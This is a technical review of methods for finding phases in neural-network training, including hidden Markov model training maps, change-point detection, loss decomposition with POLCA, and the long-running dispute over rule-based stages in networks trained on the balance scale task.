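The agreement scores for software speed data don't apply to loss curves. Software speed tends to stay near one level until something shifts it, and Costa and colleagues found weaker trends in their data than in economic or financial series. A loss curve falls through most of training, so an annotator has to recognize a change in how it falls, which may reduce agreement. If checkpoints are closer together early in training than later, a margin of five data points also covers fewer training steps early on.

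Van den Burg and Williams hid the context from their annotators, whereas a researcher studying training usually knows what the network is learning, has a theory about it and can compare several measurements. This extra information could make researchers' labels more accurate, but it could also make researchers agree because they share the same expectations. High agreement would then be weak evidence that the phases are real.

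### How to test agreement directly

In a direct test of agreement, at least five researchers who were not involved in the original training would mark phase boundaries on the same runs. Each would work alone and could choose to mark none. The instructions would have to define whether a boundary belongs at the start, middle or end of a change, and whether a plateau can be a phase. A second group could work without those definitions, to show how much of the disagreement comes from wording.

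The collection of curves should include controls. Some curves could come from a smooth formula, such as the one for deep linear networks, to see how often people mark a boundary even though the equation never changes. Others could come from runs in which the experimenter switched the data or the step size at a known moment. Researchers can repeat training, unlike the history of a software project, so running each network with several random seeds would show whether two people reading one run differ more than one person reading two runs.

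Each annotator would see some curves on a linear time axis and others on a logarithmic one, in random order. Some annotators would see only the loss, and others would also see the internal measurements. Annotators should see a few curves again weeks later, without being warned, to measure how consistently each person marks the same curve. They should name the phases in a separate task, with fixed boundaries and a fixed list of names, so that kappa can measure agreement on names without being affected by disagreements about where the boundaries are.

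The analysis should report F1 for a range of windows, expressed as a percentage of the step number, alongside the score expected if the same number of marks were placed at random. It should also report how many boundaries each person marked and how many boundaries only one person marked, since the software studies show that the average can hide both. Annotation would not take long. Costa and colleagues estimated that one person could annotate 720 series in six to seven hours. Even if a training run took ten times as long to judge as one of those speed tests, each person could annotate 100 runs in about ten hours.

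## Dividing training runs with hidden Markov models and clustering

A program that divides training runs into phases always gives the same answer for the same data, so it removes the disagreement between annotators. Its user still has to decide what to measure, how to scale the measurements and how many phases to allow.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) sort checkpoints with a hidden Markov model (HMM) in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. An HMM treats a sequence of measurements as coming from a system that is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. Each state has its own typical measurements, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Latent class analysis also sorts cases into hidden groups but ignores their order in time.

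### From training runs to a map

The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the same network many times, usually with 40 random seeds, and compute 14 metrics at each checkpoint. They include the L2 norm (the overall size of the weights), the mean and variance of the weights, and summaries of how strongly each layer stretches its input.
2. Rescale each metric within each run to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that metrics with large values don't dominate.
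3. Fit an HMM with a given number of states. An algorithm adjusts each state's typical values, their spread and the probabilities of moving between states until the recorded metrics are as probable as possible.
4. Repeat this for different numbers of states and choose among them using runs held out from the fitting.
5. Label every checkpoint with its most likely state, and draw the states and the moves between them as a diagram, which Hu and colleagues call a training map.

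For step 4 they use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L,

where p is the number of fitted values in the model, n is the number of observations and L is the probability the model gives to the data. The lowest BIC wins, so an extra state has to improve the fit enough to pay for its extra fitted values. Hu and colleagues prefer this criterion because it favors simpler models, which are easier to interpret. Ease of reading is therefore one reason for the number of states on their maps.

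The fitting and labeling are automatic, but the researchers acknowledge that they picked the metrics by hand. The rescaling is also a choice, and it makes two runs look identical after step 2 if one's weights are twice as large as the other's throughout training.

### Forks and detours

One of the tasks was addition modulo 113, on which a small transformer shows grokking, meaning that it fits its training examples long before it succeeds on unseen ones. All 40 runs started in state 1 and reached low loss in state 3. Some went there directly, some through state 2, and some through state 5 and then state 2. The direct route was the fastest. Compared with state 1, the typical L2 norm is 1.68 standard deviations lower in state 3, 0.59 lower in state 2, and 2.08 lower in state 5. In the slower runs, the norm first fell too little or too much to match state 3.

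The network doesn't enter a new state at every change that a person would mark on the loss curve. It stays in state 1 while it memorizes its training examples, even though its training loss falls almost to zero and its loss on unseen examples rises.

Hu and colleagues call a state a "detour" if some runs converge without visiting it and if a linear regression associates more time in the state with later convergence. States 2 and 5 meet both conditions. Few phase names are defined this explicitly, but the definition still depends on a threshold for convergence, which Hu and colleagues set between 40% and 97% accuracy depending on the task.

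The regression cannot show that a detour causes the delay. A run that converges late necessarily spends more time in whatever states come before convergence, so a positive coefficient partly reflects the late convergence itself.

Changes to the training setup provide stronger evidence that the maps reflect something real. When an image classifier called ResNet18 learned to sort pictures into 100 categories (the CIFAR-100 dataset), all 40 runs followed the same path. Hu and colleagues then removed two components that stabilize training, batch normalization and residual connections, and the map forked. Twenty-nine runs took one branch, with a mean convergence time of about 3,530 steps. Twelve took the other, with a mean of about 7,260. (The counts add up to 41 because a run can take both.)

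In the reverse experiment, with layer normalization and smaller batches, the addition network converged about 30 times faster and its map became a single path. But both experiments changed much more than the detour states, so they do not measure how much time a run would save by skipping a detour state.

The number of seeds also matters. If 30% of runs take the slow branch, there is a 17% chance that no run in a set of five seeds takes it, and the map would then have no fork.

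In five training runs of the language model BERT, the map forked although the loss fell at roughly the same rate in all five. The average weight first moved in one direction in two runs and in the opposite direction in the other three, but all five ended at about the same value. An observer with only the loss curves would have had no reason to separate the runs. It is unknown whether the fork affects what the models can do.

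### Discrete states from smooth data

An HMM assigns every checkpoint to one of its states, even if the measurements change smoothly throughout the run, so it can represent a run without phases only by having a single state. Hu and colleagues describe training on CIFAR-100 as smooth, with the norms of the weights rising at every change of state, yet their map has five states. The table also shows two simpler methods: an HMM that uses only the L2 norm, and k-means, which groups similar checkpoints without regard to their order.

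| Training setup | Paths | States, all 14 metrics | States, L2 norm only | k-means clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Fork | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Modular addition, stabilized | Single | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Sparse parities (finding 3 relevant bits among 40) | Fork | 6 | 13 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100 | Single | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilized | Fork | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Single | 6 | 11 | 16 |

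K-means was limited to sixteen clusters, so a higher limit might have produced more. The forks are a better indicator of whether training contains abrupt changes than the number of states, which is a poor indicator because the smooth MNIST runs have as many states as the grokking runs.

The HMM that uses only the L2 norm has more states than the HMM that uses all 14 metrics, even though the L2 norm is one of the 14 and so provides less information. The BIC's penalty for extra parameters probably explains part of this. Each additional state needs 14 means and 105 variances and covariances with 14 metrics, but only one mean and one variance with a single metric, so the penalty for adding a state is much smaller.

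An HMM can divide a run into states even when the run changes steadily. If a single metric rises at a constant rate with almost no noise, the HMM cuts the rise into roughly equal pieces and describes each by its average. More pieces fit the line more closely, and the BIC improves with each added state until the penalty outweighs the gain in fit. By a rough calculation, selecting by BIC would give 4 states for a run with 100 checkpoints and about 11 for the same run with 1,000, so the number of "phases" would depend on how often the researcher saved the network.

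Statisticians have found similar problems in other fields. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) found in simulations that criteria such as the BIC can be very misleading, because additional states may "merely mop up some structure missing in the model" without having a meaning of their own. The criteria do better when the data really come from an HMM. In a simulation from *Are Information criteria good enough to choose the right the number* (2023), the BIC chose the correct number of states, three, in 49% of trials with 250 observations and in 96% with 500. Nobody knows whether training has true states in this sense, so these results may not carry over to training runs.

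### Fifty language-model runs

In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. They used five states for every size so that they could compare the maps, and reported that five states gave a BIC close to the best throughout.

In 48 of the 50 runs, the model passed through the states in the same order without going back. The table gives the average step of each change across those 48 runs.

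| Model size | State 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410 million | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

Van der Wal and colleagues highlight a first change that recurs early in training at all model sizes, and link it to a period when the models begin to encode grammatical information. In the largest model, its timing varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps. The last change also recurs, between steps 94,000 and 114,000. Across sizes, the first change is more consistent on a linear time axis, but the last is more consistent on a logarithmic one. The timing of the first change varies by 16,000 steps and that of the last by 20,000, but the ratio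 of the latest step to the earliest is nine for the first change and only 1.2 for the last.

After step 5,000, the smallest model's remaining states last about 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. An HMM would produce similar lengths by cutting a steady drift into equal pieces, so these later boundaries may not mark a distinctive change. Agreement between seeds does not rule this out, because an HMM would cut ten similar drifts in similar places.

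The checkpoint schedule also affects the fit. The HMM treats the move from step 1 to step 2 as equal in length to the move from step 100,000 to step 101,000, because each is one checkpoint. Only 11 of the 154 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so brief early changes have little influence.

The scaling also differs from the original method. Van der Wal and colleagues say that they standardized the metrics across seeds, which could mean separately at each checkpoint or over all checkpoints together. Standardizing separately would remove any trend common to all ten runs, and most of what could produce a shared boundary. The shared boundaries therefore suggest that they pooled the checkpoints, but anyone repeating the analysis would need to confirm this first.

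The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model. Both entered state 2 early, never made the usual move to state 3, and later returned to earlier states. Their loss also spiked and their final accuracy was unusually low, so these runs look different even without the HMM.

For the largest model, the time spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final accuracy, mostly because of these two runs. The figures for the other sizes ranged from 3% to 75%. With only ten runs and four independent state counts, noise alone would account for about 44% of the variation on average, so most of those figures are unremarkable.

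The most useful stability test labeled the largest model's checkpoints with HMMs fitted to smaller models. The HMMs from three of the four smaller sizes accounted for at least 96% of the variation, while the one from the smallest accounted for 18%. The unusual runs are thus fairly easy to recognize with a different set of states. Recognizing them early is harder, because reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, even though the runs' paths diverged long before their scores fell.

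Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, used an HMM to test whether the order of the training data changes the phases. They trained Pythia models on the same text, either in random order or sorted by one of three linguistic scores, such as the age at which people typically learn the words. They fitted one HMM to the smallest model's runs under all four orders. They tried 1 to 20 states, and five was the best number by both the BIC and a second criterion.

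The runs went through the same sequence of states but spent different amounts of time in them. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that sorting the data creates no new broad phases "under this five-state model". With so few states, the model may miss a modest difference between runs by assigning them to the same state. Fitting a separate HMM to each data order would be a stricter test.

### Other change detectors

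Different algorithms can place boundaries at very different steps for the same model. *The Ignition Index* (2026) tracks a score based on how well simple classifiers can read grammatical information from each layer. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, a change-point algorithm called PELT placed a boundary at step 256, where the average score rose from about 40 to 66. The first HMM boundary for models of this size came at step 18,000 on average.

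Neither result refutes the other. The two methods use different metrics, and PELT had only 19 checkpoints, ten of them at or before step 256. The researchers also required each segment to contain at least three checkpoints, so PELT could not find shorter phases.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies change-point algorithms to the gap between a model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The algorithms detect a shift in the statistics of this gap, and the researchers interpret it as a "qualitative transition" in the model's ability to distinguish the two kinds of sentence.

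The simplest detectors use a fixed threshold. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) measures how well each layer of an image classifier separates the classes. It counts a transition whenever the measure for any layer changes by more than 5% of its initial value from one pass through the data to the next. A steady change of 6% per pass would count as a new transition every time, but 4% would never count. A network with more measured layers has more chances to cross the threshold. The researchers checked the threshold only indirectly, using ranks, and did not test a full range of values.

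### Comparing outputs between checkpoints

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* avoids choosing a metric for each ability by comparing the text that a model generates before and after each possible boundary. If p(x) and q(x) are the average probabilities of a text x over the L checkpoints before and after the boundary, one of its measures of difference is

D = ½ Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x)),

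summed over all texts. D is 0 if the two sets of checkpoints produce the same distribution and 1 if they never produce the same text. A peak in D marks a possible transition.

The window length L determines whether a brief disturbance looks like a boundary. Suppose a model always answers "A", except at one checkpoint, where it always answers "B". With L = 1, D reaches 1 on either side of that checkpoint, but with L = 6 it reaches only about 0.09. If the model instead switches permanently from "A" to "B", D peaks at 1 with either window length.

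For Pythia, with L = 1 and very short prompts, clear peaks appeared near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. The researchers compared the checkpoints on either side of each peak and found that the outputs had changed at a single checkpoint and then almost returned to what they were before, so they did not count these peaks as phase boundaries. With L = 6, the average output curve still had a peak near step 80,000, around the time the weights of one layer were changing quickly. But a wide window, like other kinds of smoothing, can also hide short phases.

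The prompts are another choice, and some peaks moved when the researchers changed them. They take this as a sign that a model learns different things at different times. That is plausible, but it also means that a boundary depends on the prompts as well as the model. The method does not specify how high a peak must be to count. Hong and Hong leave more to the analyst because they choose particular statistics of the output, such as whether word counts vary more or less than they would if words appeared at random.

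### Splitting the loss by example and direction

All these methods summarize the whole network or its average behavior, which can hide sudden changes. If 100 groups of examples each improve abruptly but at different times, each improvement accounts for only about 1% of the total drop in average loss, and the curve looks smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for such changes by splitting the loss first by example and then by direction in weight space.

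Their method is called POLCA, for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. For each example and direction, it estimates

change in loss ≈ slope of the example's loss along the direction × distance the weights moved along it,

plus a small correction for curvature. Suppose that the weights move 0.1 along each of two directions, where an example's loss has slopes of −2 and +1.5. The contributions are −0.2 and +0.15. The example's total loss falls by only 0.05, although two larger changes have taken place.

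Adding up these contributions over training gives each example one curve per direction. For each direction, a clustering algorithm then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes and discards those that fit no group.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, where they knew which output digits required carrying a 1. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but not by whether they required a carry. In the best of these clusters, 51% of the members involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA cluster.

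They also counted clusters with a "hidden breakthrough", one that comes, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss has flattened. In the same run, none of the clusters based on ordinary loss curves had one, but 35.5% of the POLCA clusters did, so someone who looked only at the ordinary curves would have reported no late breakthroughs.

This percentage depends on a generous definition of a breakthrough. It dates a breakthrough to the point where the curve's slope increases most over 100-step intervals, and even a smooth curve has such a point. On a falling loss curve, the formula as printed also picks the end of a drop, where the curve levels off, rather than its start. The percentage therefore shows that the largest bend comes late, but it doesn't show that the bend is sharp.

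The results also depend on the choice of directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues use those in which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints, and drop any along which the average loss rises over training, because this set performed best on the addition task. With random directions, the share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs fell to 3.1%, so the definition alone does not guarantee a high count. The best carry cluster was still 90% pure, so the evidence for a distinct carrying skill depends less on the choice of directions than the number of late breakthroughs does.

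They then trained a somewhat larger model on English Wikipedia, which has no answer key, and used clustering settings similar to those they had tuned on addition. A program labeled each cluster by the parts of speech that made up at least 70% of it. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. One cluster, for example, contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

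The researchers refined these labels by hand after reading the ten examples nearest the center of each cluster. They note that the refined labels are hard to verify automatically and that labels based on parts of speech miss many other skills.

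## Rule-based stages in networks trained on the balance scale task

Kangaslahti and colleagues named their clusters only after finding them, whereas an older dispute among psychologists began with stages that had already been defined. Robert Siegler had described four rules that children use on the balance scale task, a simple physics problem, and in 1989 James McClelland reported that a small network went through similar stages while learning it. Researchers argued for the next twenty years about whether the network really had stages. They found stages when they counted how many of its answers matched each rule, but not when they fitted statistical classes to its answers or tested for discontinuity. A modified version of the network later showed most of the supposed signs of discontinuity, although its designers argued that it changed gradually.

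### The task and the four rules

The scale has pegs at equal distances on both sides of a pivot. The experimenter puts some weights on one peg on each side and holds the beam still, and the child predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or balance. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot, which gives the torque, and compare the two torques. For example, a beam with two weights at distance 4 on the left (torque 8) and three weights at distance 2 on the right (torque 6) tips left.

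Siegler proposed that children who use Rule I compare only the number of weights. With Rule II, they also consider distance, but only if the weights are equal. With Rule III, they always consider both and guess when the two conflict. With Rule IV, they compare torques. He designed six types of problem to tell the rules apart.

| Problem type | Correct answer | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
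|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance: both sides identical | Balances | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Weight: only the weights differ | More weights | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Distance: only the distances differ | Greater distance | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Conflict-weight | More weights | Right | Right | Guess | Right |
| Conflict-distance | Greater distance | Wrong | Wrong | Guess | Right |
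| Conflict-balance | Balances | Wrong | Wrong | Guess | Right |

Siegler's test had 24 problems, four of each type. McClelland and Jenkins (1991) write in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections* that he assigned a rule to a child if fewer than four answers departed from it. Elsewhere they say the child's answers had to match the rule on 83% of the problems, or 20 of 24, which allows one more mismatch.

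Neither cutoff reliably separates Rule I from Rule II, because the two rules give different answers only to the four distance problems. The stricter cutoff works for a child who follows one rule exactly, since that child has four mismatches with the other rule. It fails for mixed cases, such as a child who answers the other 20 problems as both rules predict and gets two distance problems right. Both rules fit that child, with two mismatches each. The looser cutoff allows four mismatches, so both rules fit any child who answers those 20 problems as predicted, however many distance problems the child gets right.

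Siegler therefore added a second criterion, described in *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena* (Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt, 1994). Rule I requires at least three wrong answers on the four distance problems, and Rules II and III require at least three right ones. The boundary between the first two stages thus depends on four answers, and a child who gets exactly two right fits neither rule.

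### McClelland's network

The network has 20 inputs, one for each possible number of weights (1 to 5) and each possible distance (1 to 5) on each side. This coding doesn't put the numbers in order, so the network has to learn that 3 lies between 2 and 4. Two hidden units receive the weight inputs and two others receive the distance inputs. All four feed two outputs, one for "left side down" and one for "right side down". If one output exceeds the other by more than 0.333, that side is the network's answer. Otherwise the answer is "balance".

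McClelland trained the network on the 625 possible problems. He assumed that children have more experience with differences in weight than in distance, so he listed the problems with equal distances five times in two runs and ten times in the other two. This raised their share of the list from 20% to 56% or 71%. After each of 100 rounds of training, he gave the network a 24-problem test modeled on Siegler's.

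After an initial period when the network answered "balance" every time, 85% of these tests fitted one of the four rules, compared with about 90% of the children. The rules generally appeared in the same order as in children, although the network never fully mastered Rule IV. McClelland and Jenkins say that the network's answers can be scored as if it followed the rules, without claiming that it contains them, and that gradual learning can therefore produce stage-like development.

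The stages also depend on two assumptions that McClelland and Jenkins call crucial. One is that training includes extra equal-distance problems, since the network would otherwise learn about weight and distance equally fast. The other is that weight and distance have separate hidden units, without which the stages are much less clear.

The cutoff of 0.333 can turn gradual learning into stages. Suppose, as a simplification, that on distance problems the gap between the two outputs is k times the difference in distance, which is at most 4, and that k grows slowly during training. While k is below 0.083, every gap is too small to count and the network appears to follow Rule I. When k exceeds 0.333, the network gets every distance problem right, as under Rule II. Between these values, it gets problems with large differences right and those with small differences wrong, which fits neither rule.

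In the real network, k would not grow at a constant rate. The size of each adjustment to a connection entering a hidden unit depends on the strength of the connections leaving it, and vice versa. Learning is therefore slow at first, then fast, then slow again, as in the deep linear networks described earlier. This shortens the transition between rules, but the change is still continuous.

An important change in the network occurs during the Rule I stage but does not show in its answers. In one run, the distance connections were still almost random after 20 rounds of training. After 40 rounds, they were well organized but too weak to affect the answers, so both checkpoints fitted Rule I. McClelland and Jenkins then trained the network from each checkpoint on conflict problems. From round 20, its performance gradually became random, but from round 40, it reached Rule II after one pass through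 the set. Truong defines checkpoints as being in the same state if they respond alike when training is disturbed. By this definition, the two checkpoints are in different states, although both are classified as Rule I.

Siegler had found a similar difference in children. He took 5- and 8-year-olds who used Rule I and trained them on conflict problems. The older children often advanced to Rule II or III, while the younger ones kept using Rule I or became inconsistent.

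### A second network and four ways to score it

Shultz and colleagues used a different method, cascade-correlation, in which the network starts without hidden units and adds them during training. When the network's error stops falling fast enough, the program trains several candidate units to track the remaining error, installs the best one and freezes the connections leading into it. These installations are discrete events, which ordinary training lacks. In 16 networks, the program installed 24 hidden units, and the networks moved quickly to the next stage after 13 of these installations. Other transitions came only from gradual changes in the weights.

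Eleven of the 16 networks went through the four stages in the expected order. The rest skipped a stage, went back to an earlier one or did not reach the last within 300 rounds. As with McClelland's network, the result depended on biased training data. In pilot runs without a strong bias toward equal-distance problems in the data, the networks skipped the first two stages.

Shultz and colleagues also tested whether the scoring rules affected the stages. Their own rules for the middle stages were as follows.

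- **Stage 2:** at least 13 right answers on the 16 balance, weight, distance and conflict-weight problems, and fewer than 3 on the other 8.
- **Stage 3:** at least 10 right answers on the 12 problems without conflict, and fewer than 10 on the 12 with conflict.

A perfect set of Rule II answers meets the definitions of both stage 2 and stage 3, so the scorer has to decide which stage takes priority. Shultz and colleagues tried both orders, with and without Siegler's extra criterion for distance problems. In three of the four versions, the most common sequence was 1-2-3-4. In the fourth, which used Siegler's criterion and gave priority to stage 3, it was 1-3-4.

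The definitions explain why stage 2 nearly disappeared. If stage 3 has priority, a test can count as stage 2 only if it has exactly three errors on the problems without conflict and none on the conflict-weight problems. Siegler's criterion allows at most one of the three errors to be on a distance problem, so at least two must be on balance or weight problems, which a network usually masters earlier. Without his criterion, a network could enter stage 2 by getting only one of the four distance problems right.

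When both stage 2 and stage 3 fit, Shultz and colleagues prefer to give stage 2 priority because it predicts nearly perfect answers on conflict-weight problems, while stage 3 predicts only guessing. This is a good reason, since the more specific description should take precedence. The average order of the stages was the same under every scoring method, but the number of stages in a typical run was less stable.

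Their definition of stage 4 has a different weakness. It requires 20 right answers out of 24 but doesn't specify how the network must reach them. Shultz and colleagues calculated that someone who adds weight and distance, instead of multiplying them, would correctly answer every problem on this scale in which the torques differ by 5 or more. On a test like theirs, which included many such problems, adding would give about 22 right answers on average. The label "stage 4" therefore does not show that a network has learned to compare torques, and Shultz and colleagues do not claim that the network computes them explicitly.

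### How latent class analysis works

In *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, Jansen and van der Maas (1997) objected that Siegler's matching criterion was arbitrary. They replaced it with latent class analysis, which assumes that each person belongs to one of a few hidden groups. Every group has its own probability of a right answer on each problem. Within a group, success on one problem is assumed to be independent of success on another. The probability of a set of answers is therefore

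Σ (share of people in the class × product of the probabilities of each answer in that class),

summed over all classes. The program looks for shares and probabilities that make the observed answers as likely as possible. A statistical test then shows whether the model fits the data.

In a later study, for example, the same two researchers gave children a six-problem pretest, with three distance problems and one each of three other types, and found three classes. Schapiro and McClelland (2009) reprint the estimates in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*. The last four columns give the chance of a right answer.

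| Class | Share of children | Each distance problem | Weight | Conflict-weight | Conflict-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule I | 52% | 2% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Rule II | 39% | 90% | 98% | 75% | 25% |
| Rule 0 | 9% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Suppose a child gets the weight problem, the conflict-weight problem and two of the three distance problems right. For Rule II, the calculation is

0.39 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.0174.

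The same calculation gives 0.0002 for Rule I and 0.00004 for Rule 0, so the child has a 99% chance of belonging to the Rule II class. A child who gets only one distance problem right, with the other answers unchanged, has an 82% chance of belonging to the Rule I class. No one has to set a cutoff for how many answers must match.

The program doesn't name the classes, however. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007) explain in *Rule transition on the balance scale task* that researchers using the method to explore data choose the best-fitting model and then interpret each class by inspecting its answers. One objection is that the number of classes is a free parameter, and different analyses of the task have produced different numbers. Fit statistics help researchers choose the number, as the BIC does for hidden Markov models, but they don't show that the classes are separate kinds.

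A latent class model can fit a population that has no distinct classes. If children's chances of solving a distance problem were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a quarter of the children would get each possible score from 0 to 3 on three such problems. A model with two equally large classes, whose chances are 21% and 79%, predicts the same scores. With four problems, the model's predictions differ slightly from the children's scores, as 20% of the children would score 2 but the model predicts 17%.

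A good fit is therefore more convincing if a continuous model fits worse. *The balance-scale task revisited* (2015) sets up this kind of comparison by testing three statistical models of children's answers. One has latent classes based on rules. Another, the new "Weighted Sum Model", is based on the rival theory that children combine weight and distance.

### What the classes showed about the networks

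Jansen and van der Maas applied latent class analysis to answers from 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8 and to data from a simulation of McClelland's network. The latent class models fitted the pupils' answers, but some of the pupils' rules differed from Siegler's, none of the latent classes used the correct rule, and rules in the transitional period were hard to identify. The latent class models did not fit the network's data, and they concluded that rules could not characterize the network's behavior. Under Siegler's method, 85% of tests of McClelland's network had fitted a rule.

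Both results can be true. A network in the simplified example above, with k between 0.083 and 0.333, gets distance problems right or wrong depending on the size of the difference. Tests at different points in training would then show many intermediate patterns, which a few classes with fixed probabilities would describe poorly. Many of those tests can still pass a cutoff that allows three mismatches. The poor fit is good evidence against a small set of exact rules, but weaker evidence against McClelland and Jenkins, who claimed only an approximate match.

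The same disagreement arose over cascade-correlation networks. In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, Quinlan, van der Maas, Jansen and colleagues (2007) trained new networks and used a version of latent class analysis that compares several groups. The networks learned some of the rules that people use and others that no one had seen in people. The study found strong evidence that the networks could not master torque. Shultz and colleagues had reported that most of their networks reached stage 4, but a network could reach that stage by adding weight and distance instead of computing torque.

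Shultz and Takane (2007) concentrated on the unfamiliar rules in their reply, *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*. They argued that latent class analysis tends to find small, unreliable classes that are hard to interpret, and that it had done so with networks, artificial data and people. If they are right, the unfamiliar rules may come from the analysis. They did not answer the finding about torque in this reply.

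Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen (2007), in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, answered with simulations in which the method reliably detected small classes. They also pointed out that Siegler's method resembles a very restricted form of latent class analysis, so returning to it would not avoid the problem of choosing classes. The two sets of simulations need not contradict each other, since a small class is easier to detect when its answers are distinctive and the sample is large. A class that makes up 2% of a set of 500 tests contains only ten.

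Schapiro and McClelland showed that even a large class can be unstable. In the study that produced the table above, the children also took a posttest, and Jansen and van der Maas fitted a new set of four classes to it. The share of children in the Rule II class fell from 39% on the pretest to 32% on the posttest, although the children had improved. When Schapiro and McClelland applied the pretest classes to both tests, the share rose from 39% to 50%. With the posttest classes, it rose from 24% to 32%.

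The main difference between the pretest and posttest classes was that only the posttest had a Rule III class. A child who got all six problems right almost certainly belonged to Rule II on the pretest, but had a 78% chance of belonging to Rule III on the posttest, according to the published estimates. Comparing stages over time, in children or networks, therefore requires using the same classes throughout.

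### Testing for sudden change

Latent classes describe different patterns of answers but do not show whether the change from one pattern to another is sudden. To test that, the critics used catastrophe theory, which describes how a small, smooth change in conditions can cause an abrupt change in behavior. One of its models, the cusp, predicts a set of signs called catastrophe flags, and Jansen and van der Maas tested five of them in 2001.

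- **Bimodality:** scores form two clusters, one for each rule.
- **Inaccessibility:** few scores lie between the clusters.
- **Sudden jump:** as the difference in distance grows from problem to problem, the child switches to right answers and keeps giving them when the difference shrinks again.
- **Hysteresis:** the child switches back, but at a smaller difference than the one that caused the first switch.
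- **Divergence:** the two clusters become more distinct when there are more weights on the scale.

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, had already repeated McClelland's simulation and applied tests based on this theory. They found no evidence of stage transitions, although similar tests had found such evidence in children. In a second experiment, they trained networks on tasks in which the correct way to sort objects changes partway through. The results suggested that the networks learned links between particular inputs and responses instead of general rules.

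The 2001 experiment tested 314 children between 6 and 10 years old and found every flag except divergence, but it concerned only the change from Rule I to Rule II. Jansen and colleagues favored rules, but even they did not think all four stages were equally distinct. They considered the change from Rule II to Rule III probably gradual and doubted that Rule III was a proper rule.

Schapiro and McClelland gave nearly the same problems to McClelland's network and to an extended version. The table shows how often each pattern occurred when the difference in distance rose and then fell. In the Maxwell pattern, the answers change at the same difference in both directions. This pattern does not count as a flag, because gradual sensitivity to distance would produce it.

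| | Children | Original network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sessions | 314 | 560 | 1,680 |
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Maxwell pattern | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The zeros for the original network follow from the test procedure. Its weights were frozen during the test and it had no random variation, so it always gave the same answer to the same problem. It therefore could not show jumps or hysteresis, whether its training had been gradual or abrupt.

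The network's scores formed two clusters, with fewer scores in between. These clusters are also weak evidence that the change was abrupt, because any S-shaped learning curve can produce them. If an experimenter tests a network at regular intervals, most tests will fall on the flat parts of the curve, before and after the rise.

The extended network has random noise and a simple form of attention. After each problem, it treats its own answer as correct and adjusts how strongly it responds to weight and to distance. For example, if its outputs are 0.83 for left and 0.21 for right, the adjustment moves them toward 1 and 0. The adjustments last only until the end of the test.

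The earlier example with k shows how this can produce all three patterns. When k is 0.15, the network first answers correctly when the distances differ by 3, because 3 × 0.15 is more than 0.333. If k stays the same, the network answers "balance" again when the difference falls to 2, which is the Maxwell pattern. If the network's own answers have raised k to 0.2 by then, it is still right at 2 but wrong at 1, which is hysteresis. If k has reached 0.35, the network is right even at 1, which counts as a sudden jump.

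Supporters of the cusp model had treated hysteresis as sufficient evidence of a discontinuous change. Schapiro and McClelland's network is a strong counterexample, because small adjustments to a continuous quantity produced hysteresis at about the same rate as in children. However, the mechanism isn't entirely smooth, because the network adjusts toward its categorical answer, which changes abruptly when the outputs cross the cutoff.

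In another version, the weights changed during the test instead of attention. This version also produced many jumps and cases of hysteresis, but its scores fell from pretest to posttest because it had learned to favor one side of the scale. These flags can therefore appear even when a network is getting worse.

Some of the children's jumps are also ambiguous signs of a new rule. In a control test, the researchers showed nine distance problems that differed only in the shade of the weights. Nine children still showed a sudden jump, compared with 26 in the main test. Half of those 26 jumps occurred when the difference in distance rose from 1 to 2, the smallest possible step, and this was also the most common jump in the extended network.

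The network matches children's larger changes less well. On five of the six pretest problems, a child who follows Rule I should get one right and a child who follows Rule II should get four. Schapiro and McClelland acknowledge that "a few children" went straight from one to four between the pretest and the posttest. By their own figures, 23 of the 54 children who started at one and improved (43%) went straight to four or five. In the extended network, only 7 of 65 such improvements (11%) were that large.

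## The disputed compression phase of training

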